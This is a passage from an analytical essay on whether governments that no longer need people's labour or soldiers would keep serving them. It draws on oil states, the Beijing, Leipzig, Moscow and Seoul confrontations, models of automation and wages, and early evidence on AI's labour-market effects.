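Eibl and Hertog use slightly different terms for the two death rates, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large for the difference in terms to explain. Oman's rate ended up well below the Middle Eastern average of 32, while Equatorial Guinea's stayed above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

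When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Other research suggests that such institutions protect democracy from the effects of oil. *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) estimates that major discoveries left countries 8% less democratic on average than they would otherwise have been, but that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Brazil distributes offshore oil royalties among its municipalities almost at random, and *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) finds that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak.

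Norway's democratic institutions, however, have never had to protect people whom the government did not need. About 70% of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and much of that is tax on people's work and spending. Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, is much closer to not needing its people, but it was not a democracy to begin with, so its case does not test whether democratic institutions would protect them.

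Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil income per person, and one autocrat ruled each for decades, so neither oil nor dictatorship can explain why Oman did more for its people. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil money to keep as much as they safely can, and to share it widely only when they face a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during an armed rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. On this account, Omanis got clinics and schools because some of them could fight, even though the government had little need of their work. Teodoro Obiang, who took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, could leave most people in poverty while a small circle around him kept the money.

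The Gulf monarchies also complicate the claim that people have power because others need their work. Foreigners make up around two fifths of Oman's residents and hold most of the jobs in private companies. Employers depend on them as a group but can easily replace any one of them, and the government can deport those who strike. Citizens, whose work matters less, get the subsidies and the public jobs. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work together without losing everything.

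Living conditions vary too much among oil states to describe their people in general as poor. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in reasonable comfort but have little political power, a condition close to relative disempowerment. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) mistakenly list both countries alongside Venezuela as places where most citizens live in "abject poverty". Most Venezuelans did become poor in the 2010s, but that happened as the country's oil revenue collapsed. Equatorial Guinea is the better example of oil wealth alongside absolute disempowerment.

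### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that a government living on AI revenue would gain little from its people's productivity, so spending on schools, roads and reliable courts would no longer bring in extra tax. They call this loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse, and they expect it in companies as well.

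The comparison with oil states is used to answer people who expect some jobs to survive because customers prefer a human. Parents may well still want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers has little reason to fund schools, and parents without wages cannot pay the teachers themselves.

Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weak evidence. They note that an estimated 73.5% of people there lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, despite $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. But minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, so they have not freed the government from needing its people, and the country's long history of war could also explain its poverty. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison because both governments received money from their oil.

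Drago and Laine expect the curse to be worse with AI than with oil. Oil eventually runs out, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. AI would not run out, so a government that lived on it would have no such reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine connect Saudi Arabia's efforts to diversify its economy with its reforms in the treatment of women. Observers disagree about how far the Gulf has changed. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla calls its economies "post-oil and post-rentier", but according to an analysis for the Belfer Center (2026), the rentier model persists.

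Rulers of oil states still need officials and soldiers, and the few people who produce the oil can be extremely powerful. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the armed forces. Striking oil workers stopped Iran's exports in late 1978, and the monarchy fell the following February after the army declared itself neutral. A government that had AI systems to earn its income and robots to guard it would not depend on workers who could strike or soldiers who could refuse to defend it. Oil states are therefore a reasonable guide to a period when machines do most of the work but people still staff the government and the army. Once machines fill those roles too, the danger would probably be greater than it is in oil states.

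Drago and Laine doubt that people facing AI surveillance and armed drones could win a welfare state as the Omanis did. Even a ruler who gave in to a threat of revolt could go back to repression later.

Oil states, however, sell to foreigners, who can go on buying whatever happens to the local population. AI companies sell largely to businesses and consumers in their own countries, at least for now, and consumers who lose their wages stop buying. Most AI income would therefore be domestic rent in Beblawi's sense, which depends on a productive economy around it. Drago and Laine answer that such an economy need not include many people, because companies, states and rich owners could trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another. This is possible, but oil states provide no evidence for it, because their oil ultimately serves consumers somewhere. The closest match to an oil state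 would be a country that exports AI services. A country that imports them could lose wages and tax revenue without gaining any rent.

AI may also arrive first in countries with stronger institutions than most oil states had. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, a rich and long-established democracy, and Ross's results suggest that sudden wealth does little political harm in such places. China is the other leading country, and if new revenue strengthens whatever government is in place, AI would make one-party rule there more secure. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions protected Norway but doubt that many countries can match them. They also expect a country that taxes its AI companies to support its people to be at a competitive disadvantage. Above all, the institutions that coped with oil consisted of judges, officials, journalists and voters whose work the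 country still needed. Oil did not replace these people, so we cannot tell from Norway whether its institutions would survive a technology that did.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, and that share would grow much larger as the intelligence curse took hold. But a high share may not mean that a government has stopped needing its people. Ireland gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, much of it from a few foreign multinationals, yet it still funds its schools and taxes its workers heavily. The share of revenue that comes from people's wages and spending would more directly measure how much a government still needs them.

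## Soldiers ordered against crowds in Beijing, Leipzig, Moscow and Seoul

The fall of the Shah of Iran showed that even a ruler with oil money needs soldiers. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and this risk limited rulers to different degrees in four confrontations between 1989 and 2024. In Beijing a general refused to take part, but the army still killed hundreds of people. In Leipzig, Moscow and Seoul the authorities failed or backed down, partly because they could not count on the forces they had sent.

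### Beijing, June 1989

In May 1989 pro-democracy protesters filled the centre of Beijing, and China's leaders decided to bring in the army. On the afternoon of 18 May the heads of the Beijing Military Region summoned Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, from the hospital where he was being treated for kidney stones. They told him to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May. He asked what the "other weapons" on the equipment list were, and they said heavy machine guns.

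Xu refused to lead the operation. A video of his court martial leaked in 2025, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives the proceedings in English. Xu had told his superiors that a mass political movement needed a political solution. He said that if they had to use force, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that a soldier in battle knows where the enemy is, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together", and that anyone who carried out the order might become "a sinner of history".

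He refused only to command the operation himself. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, the Communist Party's representative in the unit, and left others to decide who would take command. At the trial he pointed out that he had not obstructed his troops, and his lawyer distinguished this "passive non-execution" from inciting a rebellion. China's leaders therefore kept the use of his 15,000 soldiers, and the 38th Group Army went into Beijing under other officers.

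Crowds stopped the first army columns on 19 and 20 May by surrounding the lorries. They argued with the soldiers and brought them food, and after a few days the troops pulled back. The leaders then assembled a much larger force from several parts of the country. On 3 and 4 June soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders, killing hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

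By then, foreign news agencies had reported Xu's refusal, and leaflets in Tiananmen Square had called him a hero of democracy. The prosecutor later used this publicity as evidence of the harm he had done. But too few other commanders followed his example to stop the operation. Xu's court martial took place on 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). He got five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* describes as relatively lenient.

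### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany's communist government publicly approved of the killings in Beijing, and its deputy leader, Egon Krenz, visited China that autumn. In Leipzig, people were gathering every Monday to pray for peace and then protest. The Independent reports that attendance grew from about 600 in late 1988 to 4,000 in September 1989, even though police had beaten and locked up some of those who came.

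The government meant to end the gatherings on Monday 9 October and openly threatened to use firearms. Rappler (2014) recounts that it had tanks and water cannon ready, and that the city's hospitals stocked up on blood and cancelled staff leave. About 70,000 people marched that evening past 8,000 waiting members of the security forces.

The police in Leipzig had planned for 30,000 protesters, and the historian Rainer Eckert told Deutsche Welle's *Peaceful protest* that they could have dealt with that many but not with 70,000. He added that the men had expected to face imperialists or fascists but instead faced "their own families and colleagues and children". Civil rights activists had also handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence, and some local party officials had joined a public appeal for calm.

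Local officials decided on the retreat. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in Leipzig, telephoned Krenz in East Berlin for instructions, and Krenz said he would call back. He had not done so when the crowd approached the central station, and the Leipzig police chief suggested pulling back. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives the time of the retreat as 6.35 p.m. Krenz called back after the retreat and approved it.

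Leipzig is therefore not a clear case of defection, since the order to shoot never came. The doubts influenced the officials who could have given it. An official who fears that his men may disobey, or that they may obey and kill hundreds, has good reason not to give the order himself. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

### Moscow, August 1991

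On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials, including defence minister Dmitry Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB security service, declared a state of emergency. They confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from its parliament building, known as the White House, while a crowd built barricades outside. Muscovites brought the tank crews food and put flowers in the gun muzzles, according to an eyewitness account from the Carnegie Endowment (2011).

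On the night of 20 August the plotters decided to storm the White House. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to fire on the people there. Three young men, Dmitry Komar, Vladimir Usov and Ilya Krichevsky, died in a clash with armoured vehicles at a barricade in an underpass. Yazov heard a report on the size of the crowd, took the advice of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, and told the troops to halt. Tanks had begun leaving the city by 8 a.m.

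The Moscow Times (2019) attributes the halt largely to commanders who refused the plotters' orders. Some tank crews had also gone over to Yeltsin. But the army as a whole did not mutiny, and most units obeyed orders that did not involve shooting. Even a few refusals can stop a coup if they come from the units that would have to do the killing. The refusals in Moscow also made the plotters look likely to lose, which gave everyone else a reason to wait.

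### Seoul, December 2024

South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, blaming "anti-state forces" in the opposition parties. Soldiers landed by helicopter at the National Assembly and tried to storm the chamber (Regan, Seo and Bae). Angry citizens gathered outside, and enough lawmakers got past the soldiers and police to vote the decree down by 190 to none. Martial law lasted only hours (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it gave credit both to the citizens and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

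Colonel Cho Seong-hyun's case shows how hard it can be to tell half-hearted obedience from refusal. His commander ordered him to remove lawmakers from the Assembly. Cho says he had thought the deployment was a counter-terrorism drill, and that he deliberately kept follow-up troops at the far end of the Seogang Bridge, across the river from the Assembly. One special prosecutor judged that he had been passive or had refused, and did not charge him. A second team of prosecutors charged him in August 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. They argued that he had sent soldiers with batons to the Assembly and had not immediately withdrawn them after hearing the order.

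Officers who plainly obeyed have fared worse. In August 2026 a court sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, who took an elite special forces unit into the Assembly by helicopter, to 12 years in prison, and a brigade commander to 10. Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026) reports that the judges wanted the sentences to deter anyone from joining such an attempt again. Yoon, who has appealed, received a life sentence for insurrection in February. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports that five former military and police officials were convicted with him.

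In a separate case, an appeals court sentenced Yoon on 4 December 2026 to 23 years, reduced from 30, for sending drones into North Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court found he hoped to provoke an attack and use it as a pretext for martial law. Soldiers would probably have been more willing to seize the parliament if they had believed the country was in danger. Instead, they faced politicians, parliamentary staff and members of the public.

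### How much defection matters

Four well-known episodes cannot show how often soldiers' reluctance decides the outcome. The main statistical evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. The study counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

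They recorded a defection only when a government's security forces failed on a large scale to carry out orders, so a few deserters did not count. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. By their measure, defection made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but it had no statistically significant effect on the success of violent campaigns.

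The figure of 46 needs some care, because it multiplies the ratio of successes to failures and not the chance of success itself. Suppose that nonviolent campaigns without defections had one success for every four failures, and leave partial successes aside:

without defection: 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% succeed

with defection: 46 ÷ (46 + 4) = 92% succeed

With these made-up starting numbers, the chance of success rises less than fivefold. The estimate also rests on only 94 nonviolent campaigns. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, E-International Relations' review of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, cites a smaller effect, with defections raising the probability of success by 60%.

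Soldiers may also desert a government because it is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth's data do not record whether the defections came before or after the turning point, so they say they cannot establish cause and effect. They also worry that their list leaves out campaigns that a government crushed before anyone noticed them. They had expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large-scale defection, so crowds must have other ways to win, such as strikes or the desertion of officials and business owners.

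Chenoweth is better known for the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has survived a challenge in which 3.5% of its population took part at the peak. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency, not a law. It describes past movements, and a campaign that reaches the number without building wider support has no guarantee of winning. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population joined. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%. The Leipzig march amounted to about 0.4% of East Germany's population, although much larger crowds followed it. That share mattered less to the police that evening than being outnumbered by almost nine to one.

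### Why crowds win less often now

Nonviolent campaigns have become much less successful since the years around the fall of the Soviet Union. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives these rates:

| | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All completed campaigns, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

The success rate for nonviolent campaigns had reached 65% in the 1990s. That decade may be an unusually favourable starting point, since governments that had relied on Soviet support had just lost it. But the recent rate is also below that of every decade from the 1960s to the 2000s. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the page of Chenoweth's research group, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. That figure covers a narrower group of movements,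 so it is hard to compare with the rate for all nonviolent campaigns.

In 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied on street marches, which are easy to call at short notice on social media, and neglected strikes and boycotts, which do more damage. Organising online also made protesters easier to monitor. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and violence gives a government an excuse to use force.

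By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments do. Defections have become rarer, especially in the security forces, and Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) presents this as more significant than the reliance on marches. Chenoweth thinks rulers learned from cases like Belgrade in 2000, where police ignored an order to fire on the crowd that brought down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Some police said afterwards that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Governments now train their forces to resist such feelings and purge officers whose loyalty they doubt. Some bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan did from Russia.

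The two explanations overlap. A smaller crowd is less likely to include a relative of a policeman, and people may stay at home because they expect the police to shoot. Either way, even without robots, governments have found ways to depend less on their soldiers' goodwill.

### Why soldiers refuse, and what a machine would lack

Soldiers who know people in the crowd, or who could imagine their families in it, do not want to hurt them. They also think about their own future. Refusing is dangerous if the ruler survives, and obeying is dangerous if the ruler falls. They therefore watch what other units do, because each refusal makes it less likely that the ruler will last. A simple formula puts these motives together. A soldier refuses if

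M + (1 − p) × O > p × R

Here p is the soldier's estimate of the chance that the ruler survives, R is the punishment for refusing if the ruler survives, and O is the punishment for obeying if the ruler falls. M is how much the soldier minds attacking the crowd, measured by how many years in prison he would accept to avoid it.

If R is Xu's five years and O is Kim Hyun-tae's 12 years, an officer who cares nothing for the crowd (M = 0) should refuse if he gives the ruler less than about a 71% chance of surviving. The two figures come from different countries and serve only as an illustration. An officer who would accept two years in prison to avoid attacking the crowd should refuse if he puts the ruler's chance below 82%. A few refusals can spread through an army in one night. If news that another unit has refused lowers p from 85% to 75%, the second officer refuses too, which may lower p enough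 for the first to refuse.

In Beijing the Communist Party looked likely to stay in power, and the officers who obeyed it were unlikely ever to be tried. With p close to 1, the expected punishment for obeying is almost zero, so only someone who would rather go to prison than attack the crowd has reason to refuse. Xu was such a person, but an army's leaders don't need many willing officers if they can find the few who will obey and put them in charge. Human soldiers are therefore an unreliable protection, especially when the ruler looks secure.

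Rulers can also change each part of the formula. Using foreign troops or troops from distant provinces lowers M, because they have fewer ties to the crowd. A pretext such as an attack from abroad also lowers M. Purges and courts martial raise R. Keeping soldiers away from the news stops them from learning that others have refused, and China held Xu's trial in secret.

A machine has no relatives in the crowd and can't be deterred by prison. It also has no stake in who rules next year, so news of a refusal elsewhere would not affect its behavior unless someone had designed it to. Its makers could build it to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controlled its software might be able to remove that safeguard. The people who command and maintain the machines would still have human motives, but a ruler might need dozens of them instead of the 15,000 soldiers in Xu's army, and could choose them for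 loyalty.

People could still hesitate to order machines against a crowd. Krenz did not call back in time, and Yazov stopped the attack after three deaths. Neither man was a democrat, but concern for the crowd may have influenced both. They also had to consider whether their forces would obey and what would happen to themselves if those forces refused, which they would have had less reason to worry about with a robot force.

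## An economy that no longer needs human workers

Protesters who cannot win over the soldiers can still go on strike. A strike does less damage when the economy relies less on human work, and that reliance could shrink a great deal without anyone's pay falling.

A hypothetical economy produces 100 in its first year and pays 60 of that in wages. Output then grows by 20% a year. Machines provide all of the growth, and total wages stay at 60. The government taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 20%.

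labour share after n years = 60 ÷ (100 × 1.2ⁿ)

| Years of growth | Output | Wages | Labour share | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 249 | 60 | 24% | 32% |
| 10 | 619 | 60 | 10% | 14% |

After ten years, workers are no poorer. At the start, however, a general strike could have stopped nearly all production, because the machines needed people to run them. If the later machines can run by themselves, the same strike would reduce output by 60 units out of 619, and growth in machine output would make up the loss in about six months.

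Workers can hold power even when labour's share of income is small. The oil workers who helped bring down the Shah were a tiny part of Iran's workforce, but nobody else could do their jobs. If wages fell to 10% of national income and all went to the people who kept the power stations running, those workers could still bring the country to a halt. Workers lose this leverage when machines can do the work that everything else depends on.

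### What human work would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, models an economy in which AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, growing food, delivering goods and doing science. Growth can continue without more of what he calls supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

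In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy. People may keep some of the supplementary work. Restrepo lists national security and policing among the likely bottlenecks, so soldiers and police would lose their leverage too.

People can still earn money, because computing power is scarce and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. But that also sets a ceiling on pay:

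highest wage = price of computing power × amount needed to do the same work

If the computing power for an hour of bookkeeping costs £8, no firm will pay a human bookkeeper more than £8 an hour. The ceiling does not rise as the economy grows, so the labour share falls towards zero. Let H be the computing power needed to replace all human workers and Q the computing power that the economy has:

labour share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

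Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, and that their total might one day reach 10⁵⁴. At the lowest estimate for the brain, computing power would have to double about 16 times to match 8 billion people. Far fewer doublings may be enough to do the same work, since a machine might do a job with much less computation than a brain uses.

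Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than they do now. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so competition should not push total wages below the old level. The argument weakens if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of both.

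Individual workers could do much worse than the average. Wages in each occupation change gradually if a shortage of computing power limits the pace of automation. But if computing power is plentiful and the limit is software, a breakthrough can suddenly cut an occupation's pay. This drop is certain when AI takes over the last task that was unique to the occupation.

Strikes would also lose their force in this model. At present, people and machines multiply each other's output. In the textbook version of such an economy, with a 60% labour share, output falls by about a third if half the workers stop, and to zero if they all do. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, human output is added to theirs instead. After ten years in the hypothetical economy, output would fall by 5% if half the workers stopped and by 10% if they all did.

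### The reply from comparative advantage

Some economists think people could keep well-paid work even if machines become better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do what it is best at relative to its other options. In an example from Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor is worth $200. The computing power used by the AI doctor could instead produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. As long as computing power is limited, it makes sense to use it for engineering and have the human doctor see the patients.

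Smith thinks this holds however much computing power there is, because a richer economy will keep finding more valuable uses for it. Restrepo disagrees, and argues that an economy cannot keep adding engineering while the amount of medicine stays fixed. At some point extra computing power is worth more in medicine than in engineering, and AI does both jobs. Human doctors can still work, but an AI appointment is worth five of theirs, so they can charge at most a fifth of its price, or $10 if the AI appointment costs $50.

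*On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the principle guarantees neither enough jobs for everyone nor a living wage. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Smith also takes this comparison seriously, because horses lost out when they competed with motor vehicles for city land and human care, and AI companies might similarly outbid people for energy. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same danger. Smith expects most governments to prevent this and favours some limit on the land and energy that data centres use. That answer relies on governments continuing to care about people who have little to offer them.

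Even if Smith is right about wages, people could still lose their leverage. In his example, the AI engineer and the human doctor together produce $2,200 an hour, and a doctors' strike would reduce that by $200, or 9%. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin describe an analogy in which humans are ants with something useful to trade with a far more capable AI. The ants might benefit from the trade, but they would lack the leverage to make demands.

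### Who would own the machines

As the labour share of national income falls, more of that income goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why this has not happened on a large scale before. Machines have needed workers to use them, so adding more machines without more workers becomes less and less useful, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When owners built more machines, each machine therefore earned less, and the workers who could use it earned more. Robots that can operate the machines would remove this correction, and the owners' share would rise towards 100%.

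Ownership is already very unequal. By Trammell and Patel's figures, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, while the poorer half own 1%. If the 559 of non-wage income in the invented economy went to owners in these proportions, the richest 1% would receive 302, or five times everyone's wages combined, and the poorer half would receive less than 6. Many people in that half own homes, but an ordinary house doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy.

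Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarises a slightly different prediction, in which AI gives everyone equally good investment advice and inequality stays as it is today.

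That prediction comes from Rudolf Laine's essay "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition", which also appeared as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that talent is currently hard to buy. Jeff Bezos was already a billionaire when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin, yet SpaceX overtook it with less money, according to Laine, though a commenter disputes that SpaceX had less. Rare talent gives people who start with nothing a way to challenge the rich. Newcomers would lose this route if anyone who could pay for the computing power could get a copy of an AI system with the same talent.

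Laine also doubts that politics would correct the imbalance. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that inequality has fallen greatly only because of total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. His best case is a society like Norway, but richer and more static, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position. In a worse case, the families that owned capital at the start become a permanent aristocracy.

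### Would rights outlast leverage?

If people lived comfortably but played almost no part in production, whether they stayed comfortable would depend on why governments respect people's rights. Anton Leicht's *AI & Jobs* describes three positions on that question. Leicht doubts that full automation is coming soon but thinks the question matters because leading AI developers are planning for full automation.

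In the "thin veneer" view, rights and welfare rest only on leverage, and governments will withdraw them once people can no longer strike or revolt. People's spending would not protect them either, because if the state stopped paying welfare, it could leave the money with taxpayers, who would spend it instead.

The view that people keep political power only while the state needs their work or military service fits the evidence badly. Britain, France and the United States kept universal suffrage after they stopped conscripting soldiers. Governments also spend a great deal on retired people, who have no work to withhold. Pensioners vote, and younger workers defend pensions because they expect to need them, so pensions depend on elections and on people's sense of a shared future as well as on leverage.

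The second position is the "deep utopia", in which abundance and generosity are enough for people to live well. Leicht associates it with Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and wants to automate all work. In *Life after work*, the company's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), are gloomier about wages than Restrepo and accept that pay may fall below what a person needs to survive. They expect people to live well anyway, on investments, rents and government payments.

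Their main evidence is that public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. They also point to child labour, which families gave up as machines made them richer. They calculate that if full automation raised US output tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

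There would probably be enough money to support people, but it is less clear that they would get it. Social spending rose over a century in which ordinary people also gained votes, unions and mass armies, so the trend doesn't show whether governments spent more out of generosity or because people had leverage over them. Leicht thinks the continued rise in spending after armies became smaller and more technical supports the optimists. Children who stopped working had parents who loved and cared for them, but nobody has that relationship with a whole population.

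Barnett and colleagues answer the worry that the rich would block redistribution by pointing out that the rich have failed to block it so far. Progressive taxes and large welfare programmes exist, and studies find that campaign money has only small effects on votes. But this evidence comes from societies in which everyone else still had leverage. They also draw a comparison with Qatar, where migrants do about 94% of the work and citizens enjoy minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. That comparison has a similar weakness, because Qataris, like Omanis, live well but have little political power.

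Leicht also doubts that cheap goods will make generosity painless. The life of a coal miner in 1900 would cost very little today, but nobody can buy it, because the goods and services on sale have changed. Governments also cut programmes that cost them little. The United States slashed its foreign aid, although the programmes took up little of its budget and their reported benefits were large. The people who lost that aid could not vote in the United States or put pressure on it, so they come fairly close to a population without leverage.

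Leicht himself holds the third position, the "thick veneer". Laws, habits and shared values would keep institutions working for some time after full automation, but would then decay. People support unemployment benefits partly because they can imagine losing their own jobs. A small class of owners, living quite differently from everyone else, might come to see the rest as freeloaders. Welfare would shrink gradually, and people could no longer use strikes or boycotts to win it back.

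This view fits the historical cases better than the other two, but partly because it predicts so little in the short run. Decades of stable democracy after conscription ended are equally compatible with slow decay and no decay. Oman kept improving its people's health long after it defeated the Dhofar rebels, so if decay is coming there, it is slow. No past case tests whether the decay would be irreversible. Leicht advises optimists to be careful too, because by the time the decay was visible, it might be too late to stop it.

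Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that democracy could last. They suggest that power can come from being able to destroy as well as from being needed to produce, and that a society could find a way to keep destructive power widely spread without letting anyone cause a global catastrophe. In a comment on their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a state that runs on machines would have less and less to fear from weapons that mostly threaten people, such as biological weapons, and would have a reason to treat a large free population as a danger.

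### How far automation has got

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can do from start to finish. It contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, using a professional's work for comparison. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

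Part of the improvement up to July came from how researchers set up the agents. A second AI system played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, three times its rivals' limit. The index covers only work that someone can do on a computer and deliver as files.

A job involves more than a series of separate projects. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. Even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard that Epoch sets for employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

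Effects on employment are harder to measure. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report the researchers' view that most of the missing workers were never hired. Such people are badly placed to resist because they cannot go on strike.

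RAISE US is a new nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

The two groups warn that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this caution. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) reports that the main white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. AI may well matter more now. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

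*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), however, found no detectable effect of AI use on employment across 321 occupations up to 2025. It also found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations that used AI most. The decline was largest for low earners and absent for the highest earners, which does not fit a simple account in which AI mainly harms office professionals. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

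In US business, the share of income going to capital has risen to as much as 44%, compared with a historical range of 20 to 40% in developed countries. This is still unlike the invented economy, where labour's share drops by ten percentage points in the first year. Workers still have most of their leverage and could use it to secure lasting benefits.

### Spreading ownership

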